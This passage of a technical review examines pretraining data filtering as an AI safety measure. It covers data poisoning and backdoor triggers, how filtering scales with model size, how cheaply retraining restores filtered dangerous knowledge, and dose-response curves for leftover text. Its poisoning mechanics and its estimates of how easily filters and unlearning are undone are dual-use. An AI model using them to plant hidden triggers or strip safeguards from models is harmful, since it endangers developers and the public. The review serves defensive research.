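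Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the cue (the name) always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either. Ordinary lists without the name show that the task isn't responsible. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the strength of the response to the cue is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

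Here q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the cue, respectively. As the amount of similar clean data grows, the last term approaches zero and L approaches 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. With the paper's illustrative value of c = 1,500, this limit is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples and 25% for 500.

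If the same kind of regression has no cue to distinguish clean from poisoned examples, the strength of the behaviour is n_p / (n_p + n_c + a), which is almost exactly the share of poisoned examples when the data are plentiful. A single model of learning can therefore make cued behaviour depend on the number of poisoned examples and a general tendency depend on their share. Clarke and colleagues present their model as a simplified hypothesis, and their language-model experiments cover only fine-tuning of two small models. When poisoned examples became so rare that the average batch held fewer than one, adding clean data weakened the effect again.

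The planted comments of Graf and colleagues don't fit this division neatly, because they had no special cue and yet, before instruction tuning, their effect followed the amount of planted text more closely than its share. The share seemed to matter in one comparison, though the models also differed in size. A 150-million-parameter model with a 0.01% share was trained on about 600,000 tokens of planted text and shifted by 16.0 points, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a 0.001% share was trained on about 520,000 and shifted by 11.2 points. Direct comparisons of two aircraft makers may also be rare in web text, which would have left the planted comments with little competing text.

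### Images and text

The difference between images and text probably isn't the main explanation, because image models can also learn from very small shares. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images the image generator Stable Diffusion needs to imitate a person or art style. For each of four sets of 400 people or styles, they looked for the number of training images at which generated pictures began to resemble the real ones.

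| Subject | Trained on 2.3 billion images | Trained on 5.85 billion images | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 | 1.4 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 | 1.6 |
| Classical art styles | 112 | 185 | 1.7 |
| Modern art styles | 198 | 241 | 1.2 |

The thresholds would be the same for both corpora if only the number mattered, and 2.5 times as high for the larger one if only the share mattered. The actual ratios fall between 1 and 2.5. Verma and colleagues suspect that the models' different text encoders caused the rise in thresholds, and they compared people and styles within existing models instead of training new ones. Still, a few hundred images among billions were enough when a name served as the cue.

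Behaviour triggered by a cue also responds to clean data in similar ways in the two media. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 digits that had a white patch in the corner and were wrongly labelled "7". The classifier then labelled 9.8% of other patched digits as sevens. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, this share rose to 60.5%.

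### An experiment that could decide

Four language models of the same size, each reading its corpus once, would separate number from share. If each target document had 1,000 tokens, the shares would be:

| Corpus | 1,000 target documents | 10,000 target documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 billion tokens | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The two models in each column should behave alike if the number of leftover documents matters, whereas the two models with 0.01% target documents should behave alike if the share matters. Training a model on each corpus without target documents would show the effect of longer training alone, which the 200,000-step image run could not show. A further run that repeats the smaller corpus ten times would separate the effect of more exposures from the effect of more distinct documents.

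The researchers would need to run this experiment once with a rare cue and once with a general tendency, such as a preference for one company. They would also need two versions of the larger corpus, one with extra text on unrelated subjects and one with extra text discussing the same companies without the bias. If competition from contrary examples explains the conflicting results, only the second kind of text should weaken the preference, and neither should much affect the response to the cue.

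## How model size changes the effect of a filter

Researchers test filters on small models because training a large model for every threshold would cost too much. Their results help developers only if a filter that works on a small model also works on a large one. So far, filtered models have fallen further behind unfiltered ones as model size increased. But the largest models tested are far smaller than the leading AI systems, and the trend could reverse.

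### How to calculate compute slowdown

Raw losses are hard to compare across model sizes because larger models predict almost all text better. Compute slowdown converts a filtered model's loss into an amount of training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss on target text against their training compute. With logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line.
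2. Train a filtered model and measure its loss on the same text.
3. Find where the unfiltered curve reaches that loss, and read off the compute.
4. Divide the filtered model's compute by this figure.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lowers the unfiltered models' medical loss by 10%, from 3.00 at 10^18 operations to 2.70 at 10^19 and 2.43 at 10^20. A filtered model trained with 10^20 operations has a loss of 2.70. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10^19 operations, so the slowdown is 10. If the filtered model's loss were 3.00, the slowdown would be 100.

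The slowdown can become enormous while the difference in loss stays modest. In this example, a 30-fold slowdown means a loss 17% above the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss 50% above it. If the unfiltered loss falls with compute C in proportion to C^(−α), then:

Slowdown = (filtered loss / unfiltered loss)^(1/α)

Here α is about 0.046, so the ratio of losses is raised to roughly the 22nd power.

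A slowdown can also grow when the gap in loss stays the same, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. On the example curve, a gap of 0.3 is an 8-fold slowdown at 10^18 operations and a 43-fold slowdown at 10^24. Glarou and Jaggi's document filter left a roughly constant gap in medical answer loss at all four model sizes. They didn't calculate slowdowns, but a constant gap is compatible with a slowdown that grows with model size.

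### Medical filters from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unfiltered models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The slowdown on medical text grew with model size for both document and token filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token filtering that replaced medical tokens with a placeholder.

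These ratios can be converted into model sizes. Training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. The largest document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. The largest model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, smaller than any in the series. The effect is clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain because the six sizes cover only about a 900-fold range of compute, and the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the data.

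The slowdown grew because extra compute improved medical predictions less in the filtered models. If the filtered models' loss falls as C^(−β), with β smaller than α, the slowdown grows in proportion to C^(1 − β/α). If β is half of α, 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large.

Rathi and Radford report medical exam scores only for the 1.8-billion-parameter models, and the filtered ones scored near chance. The evidence that filtering works better in larger models therefore comes only from loss measurements.

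In these runs, the training text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, from roughly 1.2 billion to 36 billion tokens. The classifier and threshold stayed the same, so the number of leftover medical tokens must have grown about 30-fold too. The slowdown still increased, although more leftover text might be expected to weaken a filter. Part of the reason is that the unfiltered models also trained on more medical text.

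### Removable modules at seven sizes

Roland and colleagues found a similar trend in larger models with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that adds a small group of extra units to every layer of the network for each restricted subject. In their experiments with real-world text, the virology module always learned from virology papers, while the rest of the network learned from them about half the time. On general text, training switched on a randomly chosen module a fifth of the time, so that the model would work with or without it.

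The other restricted subjects were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the training text. The team trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on about 1 billion to 100 billion tokens. At each size, they compared an unfiltered model, a GRAM model and a model trained without the text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp.

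As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the three missing subjects but stayed close to them on general text and virology. GRAM, with its modules for those subjects deleted, gave similar results at every size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text, while more of a larger model's improvement comes from knowledge of the subject, which a filtered model can't get elsewhere.

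They measured this with a compute ratio, the fraction of the unfiltered model's training needed to reach the other model's loss. A ratio of 0.5 means a twofold slowdown. In one comparison at 200 million parameters, GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects was 0.69, a slowdown of about 1.4 times. That can't be compared directly with a 7,000-fold slowdown, because the ratio comes from a single model's loss curve during training rather than from finished models of different sizes. The unfiltered model had also trained on only about 10 million tokens for each restricted subject, so there was less knowledge to remove.

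The trend has two weak points. The team trained the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models only once each. Below 5 billion parameters, the unfiltered models combined batches of training data differently from the other models. At 200 million parameters, this difference alone lowered an unfiltered model's ratio on retained specialist text from 1.00 to 0.76. It hardly changed GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects, so it probably doesn't explain the widening gap, but the team didn't publish the same check for filtering.

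Another experiment, at 400 million parameters, tested a filter with poor recall. The team removed the labels from half of the training text, and the filter treated that half as general text. On the restricted subjects, the filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one had after 85% of its training, a ratio of 0.85, so removing half of the target text had little effect. GRAM's ratio was 0.60, probably because its modules absorbed much of the unlabelled text, as in the earlier leakage experiments.

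Anthropic's summary of the work, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, says that the tests covered only next-token prediction and that no Claude model uses GRAM.

### Falling behind while still improving

Larger filtered models can still know more about the target than smaller ones, even when the slowdown grows with size. Roland and colleagues point out that their larger models were better, in absolute terms, at the removed subjects.

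Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much compute and the slowdown rises from 10 to 100. The filtered model then matches an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much compute as the one it matched before. It has improved, even though it has fallen further behind the unfiltered model of its own size. A developer therefore needs to know the filtered model's absolute capability as well as the slowdown, because someone trying to build a weapon would care about what the model can do.

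### Why the trend could reverse

Larger models may learn more from the text that a filter misses. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from the same amount of text (cited in *Position*, 2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question.

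Rathi and Radford warn that the effect of filtering could be "U-shaped", with the benefit growing up to some model size and then shrinking. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few that a user or search tool adds to its prompt. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, because a model without the background knowledge would have to reason through a dangerous task at length, which would give monitoring software more chances to detect the attempt.

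Briakou and colleagues' translation experiment gives some evidence for a reversal, since removing foreign text hurt the larger model far less than the smaller one. But it covered only two sizes, and translation may be easier than medicine to learn from fragments. In Friedrich and colleagues' image models, tripling the model's size hardly changed the effect of unsafe training images.

A reversal could happen because the frequency threshold for learning facts fell as model size increased in Gu and colleagues' experiments. If that trend continues, a model 100 times as large could learn facts about 200 times as rare. A filter with fixed recall leaves target facts at about the same frequency however large the corpus is, so a large model could learn leftover facts that a small one never would. The measured slowdown could keep rising even as the large model learned these facts, because average loss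 depends little on rare facts.

Larger models also train on larger corpora, so a filter with the same recall leaves more target text. At 98% recall, a filtered corpus of 40 trillion tokens contains more target text than an unfiltered corpus of 500 billion tokens with a similar composition. This matters most for behaviours that depend on the absolute number of examples, such as the 250-document backdoor.

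### What large models learn from low-quality text

Mohri and colleagues found that their larger models eventually did better with unfiltered web text. They also tested how bad the text could be by adding two kinds of junk to the unfiltered pool: made-up words in random order, and real web pages with their words shuffled.

Both kinds made a 15-million-parameter model worse but did less damage to larger models. After about 11 billion tokens of training, which meant many passes through the data, a 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when the shuffled pages outnumbered the normal text eight to one. Shuffling a sentence about the capital of France still leaves "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that they are related.

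One explanation for the difference between small and large models comes from a simplified network that has to learn several unrelated tasks. If the network has enough capacity, it can represent each task separately, and junk doesn't interfere with anything useful. A smaller network has to give up accuracy on some tasks to fit others.

A large model might therefore learn something from leftover target text even if the text is badly scanned or fragmented, and adding unrelated text might do little to prevent this. But the quality filters removed text from every subject, so the experiments don't show that removing a single subject stops working in large models. A medical filter could still keep a large model ignorant of medicine even if the model benefits from badly written pages on other subjects.

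If large models can learn from almost any text, a strict filter deprives them of useful training data whenever it wrongly removes a harmless page. Rathi and Radford argue, however, that a large model can learn the retained subjects from whatever text remains. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether the developer is short of text or of compute. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a 240-trillion-token web corpus would work better without filtering once compute reaches about 10^30 operations, which is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs.

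### How far the tests are from frontier models

Frontier pretraining used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to a 2025 source, so the newest models may use more. The table compares this figure with the largest run behind each claim, counting six operations per parameter per training token.

| Claim | Largest model | Training compute | Frontier compute relative to this run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
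| Document filtering leaves a steady gap in medical answer loss (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.03 billion | 1.3 × 10^20 | 3.9 million times |
| Medical slowdown grows with size (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 1.3 million times |
| Filtered models and GRAM fall further behind with size (Roland and colleagues) | 5 billion | 3 × 10^21 | 170,000 times |
| Filtering lowers scores on weapons-related biology, tested at one size (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 22,000 times |

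Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, but on pools of no more than 10 billion tokens. No published comparison of filtered and unfiltered models across several sizes comes within a factor of 100,000 of frontier compute.

Even a very large slowdown could leave a frontier model with considerable knowledge. If the slowdown were still 7,000-fold at 5 × 10^26 operations, the filtered model would predict target text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7 × 10^22. That is three times the compute of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model, which scored well above chance on weapons-related biology. If the slowdown were 30-fold, the filtered model would match an unfiltered model trained with about 700 times that compute. The slowdown would have to exceed about 22,000-fold to keep a frontier model's knowledge below that of O'Brien and colleagues'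 model.

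## How little text restores filtered knowledge

A filtered model can be trained on text about the filtered subject until it catches up with an unfiltered one. The amount of text this takes shows how much the filter's effect depends on keeping such text from the model. If a few pages are enough, the filter protects only against people who don't try to restore the knowledge. A model that needs about as much text as the filter removed has to learn the subject almost from scratch.

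### Two results three thousand times apart

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on the target papers used to build their filters. Training covered the papers twice, or 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps, and they report that the filtered models resisted relearning throughout. Safeguards added after pretraining lasted less than a tenth as long. Maiwald and colleagues describe the result less favourably, as the amount of training that recovers the lost performance, so 305 million tokens may be closer to the full amount needed than to a lower limit.

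Glarou and Jaggi found that far less text was enough to restore medical knowledge. Their filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles after about 100,000 tokens, or 50 passages of 2,048 tokens each. When they had also suppressed medicine during pretraining, reaching the same loss took 2.09 million tokens.

The table adds a third measurement, from the Wikipedia models of Shilov and colleagues.

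| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi | Shilov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target domain | Weapons-related biology | Medicine | Biology |
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.03 billion | 254 million |
| Measure | Accuracy on test questions | Loss on PubMed articles | Loss on Wikipedia articles |
| Target tokens | Resistance through 305 million | 0.10 million | 85–92 million |
| Share of pretraining tokens | 0.055% | 0.0005% | About 2% |

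The first two results differ by a factor of about 3,000 in tokens, or about 110 as a share of the pretraining text.

### Where the gap comes from

Much of it probably comes from how recovery is measured, since a model can learn to predict medical papers without relearning medical facts. Glarou and Jaggi's two smaller filtered models, like the 521-million-parameter model described earlier, matched the unfiltered models at predicting PubMed text without improving on medical questions.

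The text that the filter missed supports this reading. By the earlier estimate, the largest model had already read about 23 million medical tokens during pretraining. Another 0.10 million can't have added much medical knowledge, but they could have taught the model how PubMed articles are written.

The use of loss alone doesn't explain the low figure, because Shilov and colleagues also used loss, and their filtered models needed about two thirds as much biology text as their whole corpus contained. The difference may lie in the unfiltered models' training data. In the Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on biology articles like those in the test. In the medical experiment, it had trained on educational web pages, which probably included few PubMed articles. Retraining on PubMed therefore gave the filtered model practice that the unfiltered model lacked. Giving the unfiltered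 model the same retraining would make the comparison fairer.

The learning rate also affects how many tokens it takes to restore filtered knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi tried a range of rates for each model and kept the one that worked fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues report a single rate. Trying more rates can only lower the measured number of tokens, so some of the resistance at 6.9 billion parameters may be due to the rate used. The number can also depend on the training algorithm. The filtered medical model with 113 million parameters took 0.13 million tokens with one algorithm and 0.27 million with another.

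Model size is a less likely explanation. The number of tokens needed to restore the filtered medical models' knowledge fell slightly as the models grew, from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at 1.03 billion. As a share of pretraining text, it fell about twelvefold, and Rathi and Radford saw a similar decline in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. In protein models, however, Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with size. Larger protein models learned faster per step, but filtering had left them further behind, which outweighed their faster learning. The protein models all had the same amount of pretraining, while larger language models had more pretraining text, which lowers the share even if the number of tokens needed stays the same.

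The subject is harder to rule out. Medicine is common in educational web text and overlaps with the biology that the filter kept, so a filtered model may already know many of the words in a medical paper. Weapons-related biology is narrower, and a model may have less relevant knowledge to start from.

Benchmark accuracy may overstate how much filtered knowledge a model has recovered. O'Brien and colleagues mixed false versions of the target papers into the last phase of pretraining, expecting the wrong facts to strengthen the filter's effect. Scores on the weapons-related questions often rose instead. False text shouldn't teach correct answers, so they suspect it made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better. The same kind of familiarity could explain some of the recovery in other retraining runs.

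Many people could afford even the larger amount of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues call 300 million tokens "not a very large amount", and Maiwald and colleagues put the computing bill for reversing that filter at under $100. The under-$100 estimate assumes that suitable text is already available. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle, since the makers of the weapons-related test spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions. Text would be much easier to obtain for a subject like medicine, which has large public archives.

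### Suppressing the subject during pretraining

After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one suppression step, which trained the model to get worse at predicting clearly medical documents. The ordinary steps limited the damage to other subjects, and the suppression steps added about 2% to the compute.

The table shows how many PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed articles. The unlearning column covers document-filtered models that the team treated with an unlearning method after pretraining.

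| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then unlearning | Document filter with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

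Suppression multiplied the amount of text needed to restore the filtered knowledge by 3 in the smallest model and by 20 in the largest, even though the team used a weaker suppression setting for the largest. The largest model still needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of its pretraining text.

Suppression had less of an advantage on medical questions. When the suppressed model with 521 million parameters first matched the unfiltered model on PubMed, its answer loss was still 2.32 higher than the unfiltered model's. The token-filtered model matched the unfiltered model on PubMed after about a ninth as much retraining, and its answer loss was then 2.34 higher. In longer runs, the suppressed model stayed behind the document-filtered one on medical questions but ended up level with the token-filtered one.

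A very high loss before retraining doesn't guarantee slow relearning. Training algorithms keep running averages of past updates, and Glarou and Jaggi tested whether suppression and ordinary training should share them. Before retraining, a small model's PubMed loss was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's with shared averages and 0.47 above it with separate ones. Both versions needed only about 1.6 times as many tokens to relearn as the model with filtering alone. Nearly all of the extra loss from sharing disappeared within a few retraining steps.

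### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning methods are meant to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. A common one is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal activity on target text towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on other text steady.

Rathi and Radford compared RMU with their medical filters. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered one. The ratio was 3 when medical tokens were left out of the loss and 13 when they were replaced with a placeholder. The RMU model started with by far the highest medical loss, but retraining brought it down almost immediately. The gap between filtering and RMU widened as the models grew.

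The margin for document filtering varies widely between studies. It was only 1.5 times here, but Shilov and colleagues found that their filtered models needed about seven times as much text to regain their biology knowledge as an RMU model, which needed 13 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report a margin of more than ten times over circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text. Filtering did better in all three studies, but a developer who filters whole documents can't count on a large margin.

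The timing of suppression can matter more than the training objective. Glarou and Jaggi also applied their suppression objective to a finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same medical documents. This increased the training needed to relearn the filtered knowledge by only about 5% over filtering alone, whereas suppression during pretraining increased it more than 13-fold.

### Using information supplied in the prompt

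A filtered model can use a fact supplied in its prompt without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of target papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Filtering had removed the facts but left the model able to read about them. The test was easy, however, because each answer was in a single short passage. It doesn't show whether a filtered model could combine information from many papers or notice that a source was wrong, which may take background knowledge the model lacks.

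Circuit breaking complements filtering because it made the models worse at using target information in the prompt. But none of the safeguards withstood retraining followed by a prompt that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so the model may add little. They also suggest that companies that keep their models' weights private might benefit, because they could release a filtered model to everyone and let only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive papers.

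### What relearning cost shows about residual knowledge

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that how quickly a model recovers filtered knowledge depends on how its weights represent what it computes, as well as on what developers removed. Slow recovery therefore can't prove that the knowledge is gone, even though a model that merely hides its knowledge should recover it quickly. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can slow retraining in practice.

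Fast recovery is also ambiguous. The medical models caught up on PubMed within about three training steps, but this was poor evidence that they had medical knowledge all along, because their answers to medical questions suggested otherwise.

Researchers can still usefully compare models by how much training each needs to relearn filtered knowledge, provided the models share an architecture and a training algorithm and researchers search equally hard for the fastest way to retrain each one. Rosati and colleagues want such comparisons to state the algorithm and the effort spent on tuning. Even in a careful comparison, the result reflects both what a model knows and how readily it learns. Glarou and Jaggi do not settle whether suppression leaves less medical knowledge in a model or only organises it differently.

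Retraining on unrelated text gives better evidence of hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which should teach almost no weapons-related biology. The models with circuit breaking alone quickly regained their scores, so they must have kept much of the knowledge. The filtered models' scores didn't change, which is consistent with their lacking the knowledge, although a failure to recover is weaker evidence than a recovery.

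Developers also can't use the amount of text needed to restore filtered knowledge to work out how many target documents a filter can safely miss. Retraining concentrates the target text at the end, while the documents a filter misses are usually scattered through pretraining, where the same number of tokens may have much less effect.

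## Curve shapes and whether a safe residual level exists

How many target documents a filter can safely miss depends on how a model's knowledge changes as the amount of leftover text approaches zero. If models learn nothing below some amount, a developer can stop filtering once the leftover text falls below it. But if models learn something from any amount, the developer has to decide how much learning is acceptable.

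### Five candidate shapes

In these formulas, d is the dose (a residual count or share), R is the response and R₀ is the floor. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their data.

| Shape | Formula | Effect of halving the dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | R = R₀ + b × d | Halves the rise above the floor |
| Logarithmic | R = R₀ + b × ln(1 + d/c) | Lowers the response by about 0.69b while d is far above c |
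| Power law | R = R₀ + b × d^a | Divides the rise by 2^a |
| Saturating (Hill) | R = R₀ + E × d^n / (K^n + d^n) | Changes little while d is far above K, and divides the rise by about 2^n once d is far below K |
| Threshold | R = R₀ up to d = T, then rises | Changes nothing below T |

Only the threshold curve has a safe dose above zero. On a linear curve, removing each document reduces the effect by the same amount. On a logarithmic curve, or a power law with the exponent a below 1, removing the last few documents reduces the effect the most. Under a power law, a filter that removes 90% of the target text leaves 32% of the effect if a is 0.5, and 1% if a is 2.

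The Hill curve comes from pharmacology. E is the largest possible rise, K is the dose that produces half of it, and n sets the steepness. If the dose in the unfiltered corpus is far above K, the first removals have almost no effect, and later ones have more. With n = 1, removals have the most effect far below K, where the curve is nearly straight and each removal has about the same effect. With n above 1, the curve flattens again near zero, so removing the last few documents has little effect.

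The biography experiments by Gu and colleagues show the clearest threshold. It also appeared in the loss on held-out text, so it isn't just an effect of measuring accuracy. However, larger models had lower thresholds, so a level that is safe for one model may not be safe for a larger one.

A response can also rise as the share of unwanted text falls, as Clarke and colleagues found when they added clean data to their German-answer experiment. None of the five formulas allows for this.

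### Curves fitted to language models

Marosi and Antal come closest to fitting such a curve to filtered language models. In most runs they left a skill's examples in the text but excluded a chosen fraction of them from the training loss, which let them set the dose exactly. For replies to check in chess, they predicted the result from two other models at the same general level of progress, one trained on all the examples and one on none. If f is the fraction kept, then:

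odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0)

The odds are the probability of a legal reply divided by the probability of one that leaves the king in check. They rise in a straight line from the floor. When the odds are converted to a probability, the line becomes a saturating curve with n = 1. Two teams could therefore report different shapes for the same models if one plotted odds and the other plotted probability.

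On a scale of log odds, withholding examples changes the result by:

ln((f + τ) / (1 + τ))

Here τ, which Marosi and Antal call corpus support, is what the rest of the corpus contributes divided by what the full set of examples contributes. While f is far above τ, each halving of f lowers the log odds by about the same amount. Once f is far below τ, removing more examples changes little, because most of what the model knows about the skill comes from other text.

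This formula predicted the results of 15 small chess models, trained with 5% to 70% of the examples kept, with a typical error of 0.04 log-odds units. Without τ, the error was 0.92. The formula also worked for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model, though only one fraction was tested. For six other skills, its errors ranged from 0.26 to 1.7 units.

The same fraction of leftover examples can matter much more in a stronger model than in a weaker one. In chess models, corpus support (τ) fell from about 0.15 in weaker models to 0.014 in better ones. The odds at dose f are (f + τ)/τ times the floor odds, so keeping 1% of the examples raises the odds by 7% in the weaker models and by 71% in the better ones.

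Models that Marosi and Antal trained only on games without checks still predicted replies to check almost as well as normally trained models. At the first check of a new game, the legal reply to which they gave the highest probability was the one actually played in 65% to 68% of cases, compared with 68% to 71% for the normally trained models.

They also filtered web documents on astronomy, the programming language Rust, and Chinese. With every document they had labelled as on target removed, models with 300 million parameters still predicted many of each domain's terms correctly:

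| Domain | All labelled documents removed | Unfiltered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astronomy | 33% | 46% |
| Rust | 45% | 70% |
| Chinese | 34% | 43% |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) uses a similar idea for models trained on a mix of target and generic text. Its formula for target loss includes the term A/D^α, where D is the amount of "effective data". Generic text counts towards D at a different rate from target text, so the predicted loss stays finite even without target text. Adding a little target text changes the predicted loss only slightly if generic text already contributes much more to D.

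*A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026) fits straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity against each domain's share of the training data. For code, the slope was −0.62 in models with 355 million parameters, so raising the share from zero to 10% would lower perplexity on code by about 6%. But fitting a straight line assumes that the first documents have the same effect as later ones, which is what a study of filtering has to test.

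### A fit to the image-model doses

The image models of Friedrich and colleagues allow a simple worked example. In the four large training sets, unsafe outputs made up 16.6%, 20.6%, 25.5% and 26.4% of the total at unsafe shares of 0%, 1.2%, 5% and 9.6%. The calculation below is not from their paper. It uses a saturating curve with n = 1, where p is the unsafe share in per cent:

q(p) = 16.6 + E × p / (K + p)

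The middle two doses give two equations:

- 4.0 = 1.2E / (K + 1.2)
- 8.9 = 5E / (K + 5)

The solution is K ≈ 3.2 and E ≈ 14.5. With these values, the curve predicts 27.5% unsafe outputs at an unsafe share of 9.6%, about one point more than the 26.4% observed. On this curve, cutting the unsafe share by 0.1 percentage points lowers unsafe outputs by 0.03 percentage points near a share of 9.6%, 0.24 near 1.2% and 0.46 near zero.

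Four points don't determine the constants K and E well. Fitting the curve to the 1.2% and 9.6% doses gives K ≈ 2.5 and E ≈ 12.4, while fitting it to the 5% and 9.6% doses gives K ≈ 1.2 and E ≈ 11.0.

Friedrich and colleagues published a Hill fit with K = 1.2%, E = 10.6 and n = 1.16. It explained 94% of the variation between their seven models, compared with 70% for a straight line, 88% for a square-root curve and 87% for a logarithmic one. The 94% is not evidence for the Hill shape in particular, because the seven models had only four different doses and the Hill curve has four adjustable constants, including the floor. Any curve that passes through the average result at each dose would also explain 94%.

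They also cite a later model, trained at a share of 9.6%, as confirmation of the curve. The original fit already included a model at that share, so the later one tested whether the result would repeat, not whether the curve had the right shape.

The published value of K suggests that the unfiltered data, at 1.2%, was already at the half-saturation point. This estimate depends partly on the model trained on only 100,000 images, which had an unusually high rate of unsafe outputs. At a share of 1.2%, the published curve gives a rate of 21.9%, compared with 20.6% observed in the large set.

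Several other shapes also pass through the first three points:

| Curve through 0%, 1.2% and 5% | Prediction at 9.6% (observed: 26.4%) | Share that adds 1 point | Share that adds 0.1 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturating, n = 1 | 27.5% | 0.23% | 0.022% |
| Logarithmic | 28.2% | 0.21% | 0.019% |
| Power law, a = 0.56 | 29.4% | 0.10% | 0.0017% |
| Saturating above a threshold of 0.5% | 26.6% | 0.62% | 0.51% |

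A straight line doesn't fit, because extending the rise between 0% and 1.2% would give 33% unsafe outputs at a 5% share of unsafe images. The threshold curve comes closest, with 9.6% unsafe outputs, but it has an extra constant chosen by hand. It implies that a 0.5% share of unsafe images does no harm. The four curves differ by less than three percentage points at the highest dose, but their estimates of the share that adds 0.1 points to the rate of unsafe outputs differ by a factor of about 300.

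The extra model trained at a share of 0.6% narrows the range of plausible thresholds a little. On a sample of 4,000 prompts, 18.4% of its outputs were unsafe, compared with 15.6% at a share of zero. The rise is 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.8 from prompt sampling alone. If the threshold were 0.5%, the expected rise would be only 0.8 points, so a threshold that high is unlikely. If it were 0.3%, the expected rise would be 1.7 points, which is still compatible with the result, so the data neither establish nor exclude a safe level of 0.3%.

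### What a claim of safety would need

A residual level can be called safe if the response at that dose exceeds the floor by no more than a stated tolerance, with stated confidence. Showing that a level is safe requires a measured floor, several doses near zero, repeated training runs and a test that can detect a rise as small as the tolerance.

Finding "no significant difference" at one low dose isn't enough. Suppose researchers train an image model with a 0.1% unsafe share and compare it with a zero-dose model, using 10,000 prompts for each. The saturating curve predicts a rise of 0.45 points. The standard error of the difference is:

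√(2 × 0.166 × 0.834 / 10,000) = 0.0053, or 0.53 points

A measured difference would have to exceed about 1.0 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. The chance of this is about 14%, so roughly six out of seven such experiments would miss a real effect. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 110,000 prompts per model.

A safety claim should instead require the upper confidence limit of the rise to be below the tolerance. If the experiment measured a rise of 0.3 points, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be about 1.2 points. The rise wouldn't be statistically significant, but the result still wouldn't establish safety if the tolerance were half a point.

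The same problem appears in the language model trained with O'Brien and colleagues' strictest biology filter. It scored 24.4% on 1,076 fill-in questions, about the level of guessing. If the true score were at the upper limit of 26.6%, the model would keep about a seventh of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

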